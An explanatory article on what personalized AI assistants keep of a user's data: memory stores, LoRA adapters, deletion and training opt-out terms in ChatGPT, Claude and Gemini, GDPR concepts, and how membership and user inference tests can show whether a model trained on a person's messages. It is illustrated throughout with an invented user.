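# Personalized AI Models After the User Leaves: Consent, Reuse and Deletion

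## What a personalized model keeps of its user, and where

A personalized model is an AI model whose behavior a company has adapted to one person. The company can keep notes about the person, which the software passes to the model with each question, or change the numbers inside the model, or do both. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT offer the notes as an ordinary feature. Changing the numbers for one person is rarer in products, though researchers have published many ways of doing it. When the person leaves, the company still holds all of this material, some of it in files under the person's name and some in models that thousands of other people use.

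Mara, an invented user, has sent 3,000 messages to an assistant over two years, about her work as a translator, her migraines and a long quarrel with her brother. The company compiled a memory profile from these messages. It also trained a personal adapter on them, a small model add-on that only she uses. It used her chats and those of 10,000 other users in a round of training for the model that all its customers share. Later it merged her adapter with 49 others to make a new model.

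### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in tables called matrices. To produce an answer, the software converts the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another, and ends with a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process without changing the weights.

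Only training changes them. The training software takes a passage of text and checks how probable the model made each word that in fact came next. The less probable, the larger the error, which engineers call the loss. For every weight the software then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in whichever direction lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

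Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text (pretraining). Fine-tuning continues the same training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as chats from a company's users.

Fine-tuning a model on many people's chats mixes their influence from the first step. The software averages the gradients over a batch of examples, so Mara's message about her migraine tablets might change the weights together with messages from thirty-one strangers. The next step starts from those changed weights, and nobody can afterwards attribute a particular weight, or part of one, to Mara alone.

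A chatbot's model almost never changes while a person is talking to it, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a lawyers' guide to AI memory (Loomba and Leong, 2026). Instead, the application supplies the earlier conversation, or a summary of it, with each new message. But a company can collect finished conversations and train on them later. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

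### LoRA and the personal adapter

Fine-tuning all the weights separately for each user would leave the company with a full copy of the model per person. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, one copy takes 350 gigabytes and a hundred copies take 35 terabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the usual way to make a personal adapter. It leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

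W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Training changes only the numbers in B and A, which are far fewer than those in W because r, the rank, is small.

Suppose W is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so it contains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, B contains 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers and A contains 8 × 4096 = 32,768, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original. This restricts the possible corrections, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same eight rows of A. Hu and colleagues found that this restriction mattered little for the tasks they tried, and that on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough. In one of their configurations, the file for an adapted GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

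A model has many such matrices. If Mara's adapter covers 64 of them, it contains 4,194,304 numbers. This is a realistic size, since the private adapters used for comparison in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) have 4.19 million numbers per user. At two bytes a number, Mara's adapter takes up about 8 megabytes. Her 3,000 messages, at forty words each, come to less than one megabyte of plain text. The adapter's size therefore doesn't rule out that it holds some of her sentences word for word, but it doesn't show that it does.

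At the start of training, B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it would without the adapter. Any correction in the finished adapter therefore comes from training on Mara's history. The company can keep the adapter as a separate file and load it when she logs in, or it can compute W + BA once and store the sum. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA later recovers W. This works only if someone still has BA; otherwise, the company needs an untouched copy of W.

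Mind Lab (2026), a research group, argues in *On the Scaling of PEFT* that an adapter should hold the effects of repeated experience, such as preferences and habits of tool use, while facts and documents stay in outside storage. In its view, an adapter "does not store the whole person". This is a design proposal that the LoRA formula doesn't enforce, so if a company trains an adapter on facts, the adapter will store facts too.

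Personal facts trained into a LoRA adapter have no particular location in it, because the adapter's correction takes part in every calculation the model performs. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained adapters on invented personal facts for 20 test users, using a small model of 1.22 billion weights, and then measured the loss on unrelated text. The loss more than tripled on average and rose for 17 of the 20 users. It hardly changed when Li instead wrote the same facts into a lookup table built into the model, where each entry is used only after certain words. On stronger models, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, the adapters seldom did visible damage, although their corrections still applied everywhere. At most 20% of users got worse answers to indirect questions about their facts.

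Sui and colleagues studied how much of a personal adapter is specific to its owner. They took adapters trained separately for different people, extracted 32 directions of change common in one group, and measured how much of the change in other people's adapters these directions accounted for. The 32 directions were less than 1% of those available but accounted for 54% to 68% of the change, measured by its squared size, compared with 0.78% for random directions. So perhaps half of what looks private in Mara's file is a correction that many other users' files would also contain.

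Based on this, they built LINEUP, which trains a bank of shared corrections on one set of users and then fits only eight numbers for each new user. It beat private adapters on all 12 of their measures. When a new user leaves, their eight numbers and history remain. If a departing user's data helped train the bank, its influence remains in weights that everyone uses.

Li reports that deployed systems mostly rely on notes and retrieval, so most people who use an assistant today probably have no personal adapter. Investors are betting that this will change, at least for business customers. According to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn*, the company was founded in April 2026, sells LoRA fine-tuning to other companies, and plans hardware for personal AI.

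### The places where one user's data ends up

The chat log holds Mara's messages and the assistant's replies, and often the files she uploaded or the contents of an email account she connected.

The company also keeps records about a user in a memory store, outside the model's weights. Software reads the chats and extracts short statements ("works as a translator") or writes a running summary. These records include guesses. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system might wrongly conclude that the user no longer has the allergy. The chat log doesn't state such a guess, so searching the log for it would turn up nothing. The records are also stored separately from the chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting the original chat does not automatically delete a saved memory.

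Many systems also keep a search index to find relevant notes. A separate model converts each message or memory into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Mara asks for dinner suggestions, the software converts her question too and fetches the notes whose lists are closest, even if they share no words with it. The index is often a separate database, so a company that deletes only the text still keeps a numerical trace of what it was about.

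Before any training, the company has to prepare a training set, which is another copy of the user's data and can contain much more than the original messages. *AI-native Memory 2.0* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes Second Me, an open-source system that keeps a person's data in three layers: the raw documents, a written memory with a short biography and preference tags, and a model fine-tuned on the person's data. To train that model, the software picks out people and topics from the documents and has a language model write new examples about them, so the training set includes text about the person that the person never wrote. Companies may also strip names from training copies and store them for longer than the chats. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for years if the user has agreed to training.

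The personal adapter is also a file. *DPPM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a network generates a LoRA adapter from the user's interaction history. Deleting such an adapter achieves little if the company keeps the history, because the company can generate the adapter again.

Once shared weights have been fine-tuned on Mara's chats and those of 10,000 others, her contribution is no longer in a separate file. If the others wrote about as much as she did, she supplied about one message in 10,000. Her share of the data is a poor guide to her influence, though, because a common remark changes the weights little, while an odd one that she repeated forty times may change them noticeably. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) calls removing one person's data from shared weights computationally infeasible without retraining. It proposes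 keeping that data out of the shared weights from the start, in a deletable file of 2 to 5 megabytes per user.

Data can also pass between models. In model merging, engineers combine the weights of several models or adapters into one, for example by averaging them, as Mara's company did with her adapter and 49 others. In distillation, they train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. If the company distilled the merged model, the new model might still reproduce habits that came from Mara's adapter, even though none of her messages would be in its training data.

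Finally there are backups, the copies of all this that a company makes at intervals in case a system fails.

One reason to keep a user's history, a written profile and a trained adapter is that a model can make more accurate predictions with all three than with the adapter alone. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter for each of the 100 users with the longest histories in a public benchmark. The average error in predicting how a user would rate a product was 0.223 points without personalization, 0.179 with the adapter alone, and 0.143 with the adapter, a written profile and one item retrieved from the user's history.

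### What ordinary deletion reaches

Ordinary deletion means that the company looks up everything filed under an account and erases it. For Mara it would go roughly as follows.

| Place | What it holds of Mara's | Does deletion by account reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | 3,000 messages and the replies | Yes |
| Memory store | Her profile | Yes, often as a separate step |
| Search index | Embeddings of her messages and memories | Yes, if the company erases them along with the text |
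| Personal adapter | About 4.2 million numbers in one file | Yes, if the company counts it among her records |
| Training set | Copies of her chats, perhaps without her name | Only if a link to her account survives |
| Shared weights | An influence mixed with that of 10,000 others | No |
| Merged model | Her adapter's changes, combined with 49 others | No |
| Distilled model | Nothing so far | No |
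| Backups | Older copies of any of these | Not at once; usually when the backup expires |

De-identifying a training copy by removing Mara's name protects her if the copy leaks, but it also makes the copy harder to find when she asks for its deletion. If the company restores an old backup after a failure, the deleted records come back unless somebody has kept a list of deletions and runs them again.

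The table's divide between files and weights matches what researchers report about memory systems in general. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, rates memory outside the weights as having the strongest support for permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside the model as having the weakest support for audits and deletion. The personal adapter falls between the two. Nobody can easily read it or remove a single fact from it, but anyone with access can delete the whole adapter as long as it stays a separate file. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed systems keep memory in stores that people can inspect because memory in the weights is hard to audit, delete and update.

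### Five terms from data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supplies most of the vocabulary for what Mara may demand.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A user's messages plainly qualify. Conclusions about the user can also qualify. Loomba and Leong note that California's privacy law expressly covers inferences that a company uses to profile a consumer. It is much less clear whether a model's weights qualify.

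The controller is the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for that use. For a consumer app, the controller is normally the company that provides it. For an assistant at work, it is often the employer, with the AI company acting on the employer's instructions.

Consent is a person's freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to a use of their data. Mara can withdraw it at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier use, including training, unlawful. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a company may rely instead on its contract with her or on its "legitimate interests".

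Under purpose limitation, a controller that collected data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Mara wrote her messages to get answers, so training a model for other customers is a different purpose, and the company must be able to justify it.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to erasure, which lets them have a controller delete their personal data in certain cases, such as when the controller no longer needs the data, or when the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground for processing remains. The right does not cover data that the controller must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, among other exceptions.

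### How the relationship ends

Mara may close her account. This is the simplest ending, and the one for which companies have built their deletion routines.

A user may withdraw her consent to training but keep using the assistant. The company then has to stop training on her chat log and profile but leave both in place.

The company may be sold or shut down without Mara having done anything, and she may not hear of it in time to object. Her chats, her adapter and the models trained on her data are assets. A buyer may want them for a purpose she never considered, and an insolvency administrator may try to sell them to pay creditors.

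When a translator who has her account through work leaves the job, her employer usually still controls the workspace and remains a customer. The employer may have good reasons to keep her work correspondence. It is less clear whether the employer should keep an adapter trained on two years of her translations, because it could go on using the adapter to produce text in her style after it has stopped paying her, and because the adapter was also trained on her remarks about migraines.

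If Mara dies, the rules for her data depend on the country, because the GDPR does not cover dead people's data and leaves the matter to national law. Her relatives may disagree about whether to keep a model that writes like her. Her chats about the quarrel also contain information about her brother, who is alive and has his own rights.

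## What deleting a chat or an account removes in current assistants

When a user deletes a chat in ChatGPT or Claude, it disappears from view at once, and the company allows itself up to 30 days to erase it from its systems. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner or chooses another period. All three companies make exceptions, including several for copies they use to improve their models.

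### Deletion terms in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The terms below applied to personal accounts in the second half of 2026. The ChatGPT terms come mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *US privacy policy*. The Claude terms come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and the Gemini terms come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

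| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chat | Erased within 30 days | Erased within 30 days | Possible at any time; no delay stated |
| Memories from that chat | A saved memory stays | Memory entries stay | Gemini stops using the chat to personalize answers; saved instructions stay |
| Deleting a memory | Logs of it may remain for 30 days | A reset permanently deletes all memories; no delay stated | Possible in the memory summary; no delay stated |
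| Deleting the account | Erased within 30 days | No separate period stated | Ends storage of some usage data; no delay stated |
| Main exceptions | De-identified chats; security; legal duties | Chats flagged for rule-breaking, 2 years, and their safety scores, 7 years; feedback, 5 years; legal duties | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years; security, fraud and legal needs |
| Opting out of training | Covers new conversations | Covers past and new chats | Covers future chats |
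| Models already trained | No removal promised | The data stays in | No removal promised |

OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI set their own terms, so their users can't rely on any of these periods.

The exception for de-identified chats matters most to someone who has allowed training. OpenAI may already have removed identifying details from such a user's chats and unlinked them from the account. If so, deleting the chats or the account doesn't delete those copies, and OpenAI gives no date by which it will erase them. Anthropic limits how long it keeps copies in its training pipelines to five years. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps the reviewed chats even if the user then deletes everything.

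Uploaded files can also remain after the user deletes the chat. ChatGPT may save an upload in a part of the account called Library, and the copy stays there until the user deletes it from Library. If Mara had uploaded a letter from her neurologist, deleting the conversation about it might leave the letter in her account.

### How a memory outlasts its chat

Suppose Mara mentions in a chat that she has started a new migraine tablet, and the memory software saves a statement about it. When she deletes the chat, the company erases the transcript. It erases the statement too only if its engineers recorded which chat the statement came from and programmed the delete button to use that record. Even then, it would be unclear whether to erase the statement if she had mentioned the tablet in twelve chats and deleted only one.

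To fully remove a saved memory from OpenAI's ChatGPT, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first shared the information, then check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. If she turns memory off but keeps her chats, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats when she turns it on again. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often, but doesn't delete the source.

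When a user only deletes a chat, OpenAI gives no period for removing the memory summary built from it and warns that updates can take time. OpenAI keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reported in the headline that the summary can survive for 30 more days, but OpenAI's page does not support this. OpenAI applies the 30 days to two other things, both of which Rojas quotes correctly later in the article. It may keep logs of deleted saved memories for that long, for safety and debugging, and it schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days after a user switches off "Reference chat history".

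The older version of Claude's memory combined a user's chats into one summary and updated it within 24 hours of any deletion, which removed what had come from the deleted chat. By August 2026, Anthropic had moved most users to a new version, which saves separate topics during a chat and keeps them after the user deletes the chat. The user can open the list of topics and delete them one by one, but has to know that deleting the chat does not remove them.

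By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, so it would remember Mara's migraines only if she had allowed it to save such topics. If she later withdrew that permission, Claude would remove the sensitive entries. It might well save her quarrel with her brother without that permission, because Anthropic lists the people in a user's life among the things Claude remembers.

In August 2026, an owner who turned off memory for a company's Claude workspace erased every member's entries. By November, turning memory off left the entries in place, and Claude could use them again if an owner turned it back on. Members could neither see nor delete their entries while memory was off. An employee who wants to clear her entries therefore has to do it while memory is still on.

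### Opting out of training

Anthropic's training opt-out covers more past chats than those of the other two companies. If a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats for future training. OpenAI promises only to exclude new chats, which doesn't rule out later training on old ones. A ChatGPT user who wants the old chats excluded should also delete them, though deletion won't remove copies already separated from the account.

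Giving feedback on a chat can allow a company to train on it even if the user has opted out of training. If Mara had opted out in ChatGPT and then pressed thumbs-down on a bad translation, OpenAI could train on the entire conversation, including anything she had said about her health. When a user sends feedback to Google, it likewise collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, even if they have turned off the setting that saves their activity.

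Each company also offers a type of chat that it doesn't use for training. OpenAI may keep its temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, even when the user has otherwise allowed training.

None of the three offers to remove a person's chats from a model already trained on them. Anthropic says most plainly that the data remains in finished models and in any training run already under way. OpenAI will consider requests to correct or remove inaccurate statements about a person in ChatGPT's answers, subject to the law and its models' technical limits. Whether the law can require more depends on whether a model's weights are personal data.

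Anthropic introduced its present terms in 2025. Until then, it trained on chats only if the user had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). In August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* announced that users of the Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow this training. Anthropic planned to apply the policy from September 28, but its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* moved the date to October 8. After that, existing users had to choose before they could continue. Accounts under its commercial terms, such as those for companies and schools, were exempt.

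Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training on their chats. The longer period covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so adding a message to a two-year-old chat may be enough to extend its retention.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler, who works for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. The two descriptions are compatible, because users had to answer a question on a screen but, as Wheeler read the policy, anyone who didn't disable the setting had allowed training. A company that later relies on such permission needs a record of what each user saw and chose, and when.

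### The 2025 order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a company's deletion periods. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, and in 2025 it and other plaintiffs obtained an order that made OpenAI keep chats its users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most businesses that used its API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans.

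While the order was in force, a chat that a user deleted disappeared from view, but OpenAI had to keep a copy indefinitely. It put these copies in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The order did not affect some API customers because their contracts provided for zero retention, which meant OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers.

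OpenAI asked the court to reconsider and appealed, arguing that the demand was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users. Its duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, and it also no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. But the plaintiffs still wanted certain data from April to September, and in October 2025 OpenAI was still storing a limited set of it. A Canadian who deleted a ChatGPT conversation in June 2025 therefore can't assume it was gone by July, or even by the end of that year.

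### Tracing which models used a person's data

Mara might ask the company which of its models were trained on her data. Her chats and memories are easy to find. Loomba and Leong compare stored memories to a conventional database of personal information, which staff can search by account. A model's weights contain no list of its training data, so the answer depends on records the company made when it trained the model. The company would need roughly the following records, shown here with invented entries for Mara.

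| Record | What it links | Mara's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Account to messages | Account 4417; 3,000 messages |
| Settings history | Account to dates of permission | Training allowed until March 3 |
| Training-set list | Messages to training examples | 2,600 examples in set 12 |
| Run log | Training set to run and finished model | Set 12; February 20 to March 15; shared model 5 |
| Adapter register | Account to adapter and its training data | Adapter 4417, trained on all 3,000 messages |
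| Merge record | Adapters to merged model | Adapter 4417 and 49 others; merged model 2 |
| Distillation record | Existing model to new model | None so far |

Staff start from Mara's account number, look up her messages, find the training sets that include them, and identify the runs and models that used each set. They use the dates to work out what the company promised her. Mara withdrew her permission on March 3, when the run for shared model 5 was already under way. Under terms like Anthropic's, her data would stay in that model, and the company would leave it out of the next one. If the next run started on March 20 but used a copy of the training set saved on March 1, it would still include her data unless someone had checked her settings again.

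The training-set list must also cover any examples that a language model wrote about Mara. A search for her own sentences would miss these, so the company has to mark each one with her account number, or a code that stands for it, when creating it.

De-identifying the training set removes the link between messages and training examples. Google says it doesn't delete reviewed chats when users delete their activity because those chats are no longer linked to the account. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that can show it can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to carry out an erasure request, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Mara could supply an export of her chats for the company to compare with the training set. The comparison would find messages copied word for word, but probably not ones that software had rewritten.

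Some gaps in the training records matter less for a person who wrote a lot. Suppose set 12 holds 30 million examples in random order, and the engineers stopped the run after 60% of them without recording which ones the model had trained on. Any particular example has a 60% chance of having been used. For someone with two examples in the set, the chance that neither was used is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. For Mara, who has 2,600, the chance that none was used is practically zero. The company can tell her that the model learned from her messages, but not whether it learned from the one about the tablets.

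If the run log is missing, the company has a training set and a model but no record linking them. It would have to test the model for signs of her data, which gives evidence of varying strength. A missing merge record is just as bad, because the file for merged model 2 doesn't show that adapter 4417 went into it.

The order of deletion matters for the same reason. If the company erases Mara's account, her adapter and every mention of account 4417 on the first day, it can no longer trace which shared and merged models are affected. It should identify and record those models before deleting anything. OpenAI keeps an audit record of each erasure request to verify that it complied. A similar record for Mara could contain only a request number, the dates, and the names of shared model 5 and merged model 2, with none of her messages.

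Some products don't keep enough records for such a check. On Claude's Enterprise plan, the audit log records when an owner switches memory on or off for the organization, but Anthropic doesn't log changes individual members make to their memories. An employee who deleted an entry about her health before leaving couldn't use that log to prove the deletion.

Mara should first export her chats and memories, since she may need them to identify her data later. Then she can turn off training, delete her memories while the memory controls still work, delete her chats and saved files, and finally close her account. Those steps would delete most of what companies like OpenAI and Anthropic store under a user's name. Her own company also has an adapter, and she should explicitly ask it to delete that and to list every model trained on her chats or merged with her adapter.

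## Testing whether a model reveals that a person's data trained it

If the run log is missing, Mara's company can test shared model 5 for signs that it was trained on her messages. A membership inference test estimates whether the training data included a specific text, such as her message about the migraine tablets. A user inference test estimates whether the training data included anything Mara wrote. Researchers call both tests "attacks" because an outsider could use them to learn, for example, that someone's chats helped train a model for patients with a rare disease. An auditor can run the same tests to fill gaps in a company's records or to check a deletion.

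### The steps of a membership test

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has already seen a text. To measure the loss, the tester runs the text through the model and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual tokens (words or pieces of words):

loss = −(1/n) × sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it)

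On its own, the loss is a poor guide, because some sentences are easy for any model. A tester therefore also measures the loss under a reference model that never saw the data, and looks at the difference. With invented figures:

| Text | Loss, reference model | Loss, tested model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thank-you note, not in the training data | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Mara's message about the tablets, in the training data | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

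A tester who looked only at the tested model's loss would pick the thank-you note as the training text. The drop in loss from fine-tuning points instead to Mara's message, where the typical probability of a token rose from about 2% to about 7%.

The tester then sets a threshold, say 0.8, and classifies every text with a larger drop as training data. To measure how often this is wrong, the tester needs some texts that the company is known to have trained on and some that it is known not to have. The true positive rate is the share of the first group above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of the second. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

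Many papers sum up a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test with a decent AUC can still be of little use for accusing anyone. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that one older test had an AUC of 0.703 but found only 3.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

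### Results on fine-tuned models and adapters

These tests can partly distinguish an adapter's training texts from other texts, though some researchers thought the training data safe because training an adapter changes so few numbers. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) applied 15 tests to LoRA adapters for three models. They had trained the adapters on news items, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions, and they compared 512 training texts with 512 others each time. On Llama-2, which has 7 billion weights, the best test reached an AUC of 0.765 for the news, 0.721 for the conversations and 0.775 for the exam questions.

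Those adapters had made three passes over their training data. After ten passes, the best AUC was close to 1, although by then the models were getting worse at predicting new text. A personal adapter has little training data, so a company may be tempted to train on it many times.

The best reference is usually the original model before fine-tuning. It differs from the tested model only in what fine-tuning changed, so the effects of common phrases and general knowledge largely cancel out. Adding it raised Ran and colleagues' best AUC on the exam questions from 0.689 to 0.775. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, removing the reference cut the AUC from 0.837 to 0.569. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, found the same benefit with diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. Their test had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 on two such models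 with the original as reference, and 0.61 and 0.64 without it.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the original model with a smaller one from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.774, and with a model from another family it fell to 0.673. Testing a personal adapter doesn't require a substitute model, because the adapter works only on top of its original model. Anyone who can run the adapter can therefore score a text with it switched on and again with it switched off.

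Two tests published in 2026 find more members because they look at where in a text the loss fell. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses only the places where the tested model's first guess is wrong. Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the push is 0.05 for a token at 95% and 0.98 for a token at 2%. Signs of training are therefore concentrated at the hard places, where the correct token has gained probability without becoming the first guess. The test divides the total gains in log-probability at those places by the total losses. On GPT-2, a small model, fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, it found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier test.

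Chen and colleagues compare the two models over short runs of tokens, called windows, and count the windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. Each window counts equally, however large the difference. They chose this design after examining more than 10 million tokens and finding that the largest drops in loss did not indicate that a text was in the training set. Those drops came from terms common throughout the training set, which the model had learned to predict in any text of that kind. A model fine-tuned on translators' chats would get much better at predicting "source text" in all such chats, including those it wasn't trained on. Across eleven datasets, the windowed test had an average AUC of 0.839 and identified 14.6% of training texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The strongest earlier tests reached 0.754 and 5.2%.

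How the company fine-tuned the model makes a large difference. Ilić and colleagues trained three models on the same news articles, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, and measured the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Model | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

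Guessing would find 1%, so the smallest adapter revealed almost nothing. But the protection is weaker in larger models, and many models now in use are far larger than Llama-2.

A lower LoRA rank also gave more protection in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Their test found 14.6% of members after full fine-tuning, 7.4% with adapters of rank 64 and 1.8% with rank 8, the rank of Mara's adapter. But the low-rank models also predicted new text less well, and the paper cites work suggesting that LoRA offers no dependable protection when the models being compared perform equally well. A low rank does not guarantee safety either, since the Llama-2 news adapter with an AUC of 0.765 in *LoRA-Leak* had a rank of only 4.

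Dropout, which switches off a random part of the adapter at each training step, helped more reliably. Ran and colleagues used a dropout rate of 95%, which cut the best AUC by up to 0.154 while the models worked about as well as before.

Results from one model may not hold for another, or for the same model trained on different data. Chen and colleagues could not identify the training data of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on synthetic lessons (AUC 0.505), while Ilić and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.95 and above on GPT-2 with three other datasets. A company therefore has to test its own model to find out how much it reveals.

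Chat messages are often short, which makes them harder to test. Mara's average forty words. The windowed test had an AUC of 0.833 on texts of 512 tokens, but only 0.606 on texts cut to 64 tokens. Ilić and colleagues also found more false alarms among short texts. The non-members wrongly flagged as members averaged 94 tokens, while non-members overall averaged 363. Testing a whole conversation is therefore better than testing a single message.

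These tests also depend on exact wording. Chen and colleagues tested a model whose developers had first paraphrased the most influential training texts, and the AUC dropped to 0.494, no better than guessing. The model performed as well as before. If Mara's company had a language model rewrite her messages before training, a test with her original messages might be negative even though the model had learned about her migraines.

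### How far to trust a positive result

Whether to believe a positive result depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the data had been used in training. Ilić and colleagues achieved a true positive rate of about 40% and a false positive rate of about 1% on a GPT-2 fine-tuned on news. If an auditor applied a test with those rates to 10,000 chats, it would flag about 40% of the chats used in training and 1% of the others.

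| | If 1% were members | If half were members |
|---|---|---|
| Members the test flags | 40 of 100 | 2,000 of 5,000 |
| Non-members it flags | 99 of 9,900 | 50 of 5,000 |
| Share of flagged chats that were members | 40 of 139, or 29% | 2,000 of 2,050, or 98% |

In general, if b is the share of members among the candidates:

chance that a positive is right = (true positive rate × b) / (true positive rate × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

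An outsider who runs the test on chats from all over the internet is in the first situation or a worse one, so most of the alarms will be false. An auditor who already knows that the company drew its training set from half of the chats being tested is in the second situation.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, so a company can't use a single negative to show that it didn't train on a person's chat. This test misses 60% of members. If half of the chats were members, a chat that the test doesn't flag still has a 38% chance of being one (3,000 of 7,950).

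Testing many of a person's messages gives better evidence than testing one. Suppose the company knows that set 12 contains 2,600 of Mara's messages, but not whether it trained shared model 5 on set 12. If it didn't, a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 26 of them. If it did, and the test finds 40% of members, it would flag about 1,040. With a test that finds only 1.8%, the figures would be 26 and 47, and that gap is too small to rely on. The 1% rate comes from other people's chats, and Mara's medical and translation vocabulary might raise hers to 2%. Her messages also resemble each other, so if the test wrongly flags one, it is likely to flag others for the same reason.

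### Testing for a person instead of a text

A membership test requires the training text, which may no longer exist. User inference works with other texts by the same person, so Mara's brother or a former employer could test for her data using emails she never entered into the assistant.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, were the first to study this for large language models. Their score for m texts by one person is:

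score = (1/m) × sum of log [p(text, under the fine-tuned model) / p(text, under the reference model)]

For each of the m texts, the tester divides the text's probability under the fine-tuned model by its probability under the reference model and takes the logarithm. The score is the average of these logarithms. It is positive if fine-tuning made the person's writing more probable, and if it is above a threshold, the tester decides that the person's data was in the training set. This works only if texts by the same person resemble each other more than texts by different people do. Identifying the author of an anonymous text relies on the same resemblance.

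The researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-weight model on texts from some users and left the other users out. They kept back a tenth of each user's texts for the test. For news articles, they treated each website as a user.

| Dataset | Users | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Enron company emails | 136 senders | 0.88 |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 0.56 |

With one email, the test reached an AUC of 0.73 on the Enron data. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it found only 4.4% of the Enron users whose emails were in the training data, and at 5% it found 27.9%. So in 2023 the method could rank users by how likely their emails were to be in the training data, but it could seldom identify a particular user with confidence.

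A person is more exposed if they supplied a large share of the training data or write unlike everyone else. Kandpal and colleagues derived this for an ideal case in which both models have learned their data perfectly and the reference model learned from everyone except the person. The expected score is at most α × χ², where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² measures how much their writing differs from the rest. Mara supplied about one in 10,000 of the examples behind shared model 5, so her expected score would stay close to zero unless χ² were in the thousands. The Reddit users in the study each supplied a few ten-thousandths of the data on average, and the test did only slightly better than guessing on them.

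Repeated phrases increase the risk that a model reveals whose data trained it. Inserting the same ten tokens into all of a Reddit user's training comments raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. Anyone who signs every message in the same unusual way faces a similar risk. Duplicate texts also increase the risk, and removing each news site's duplicates lowered the AUC from 0.657 to 0.591.

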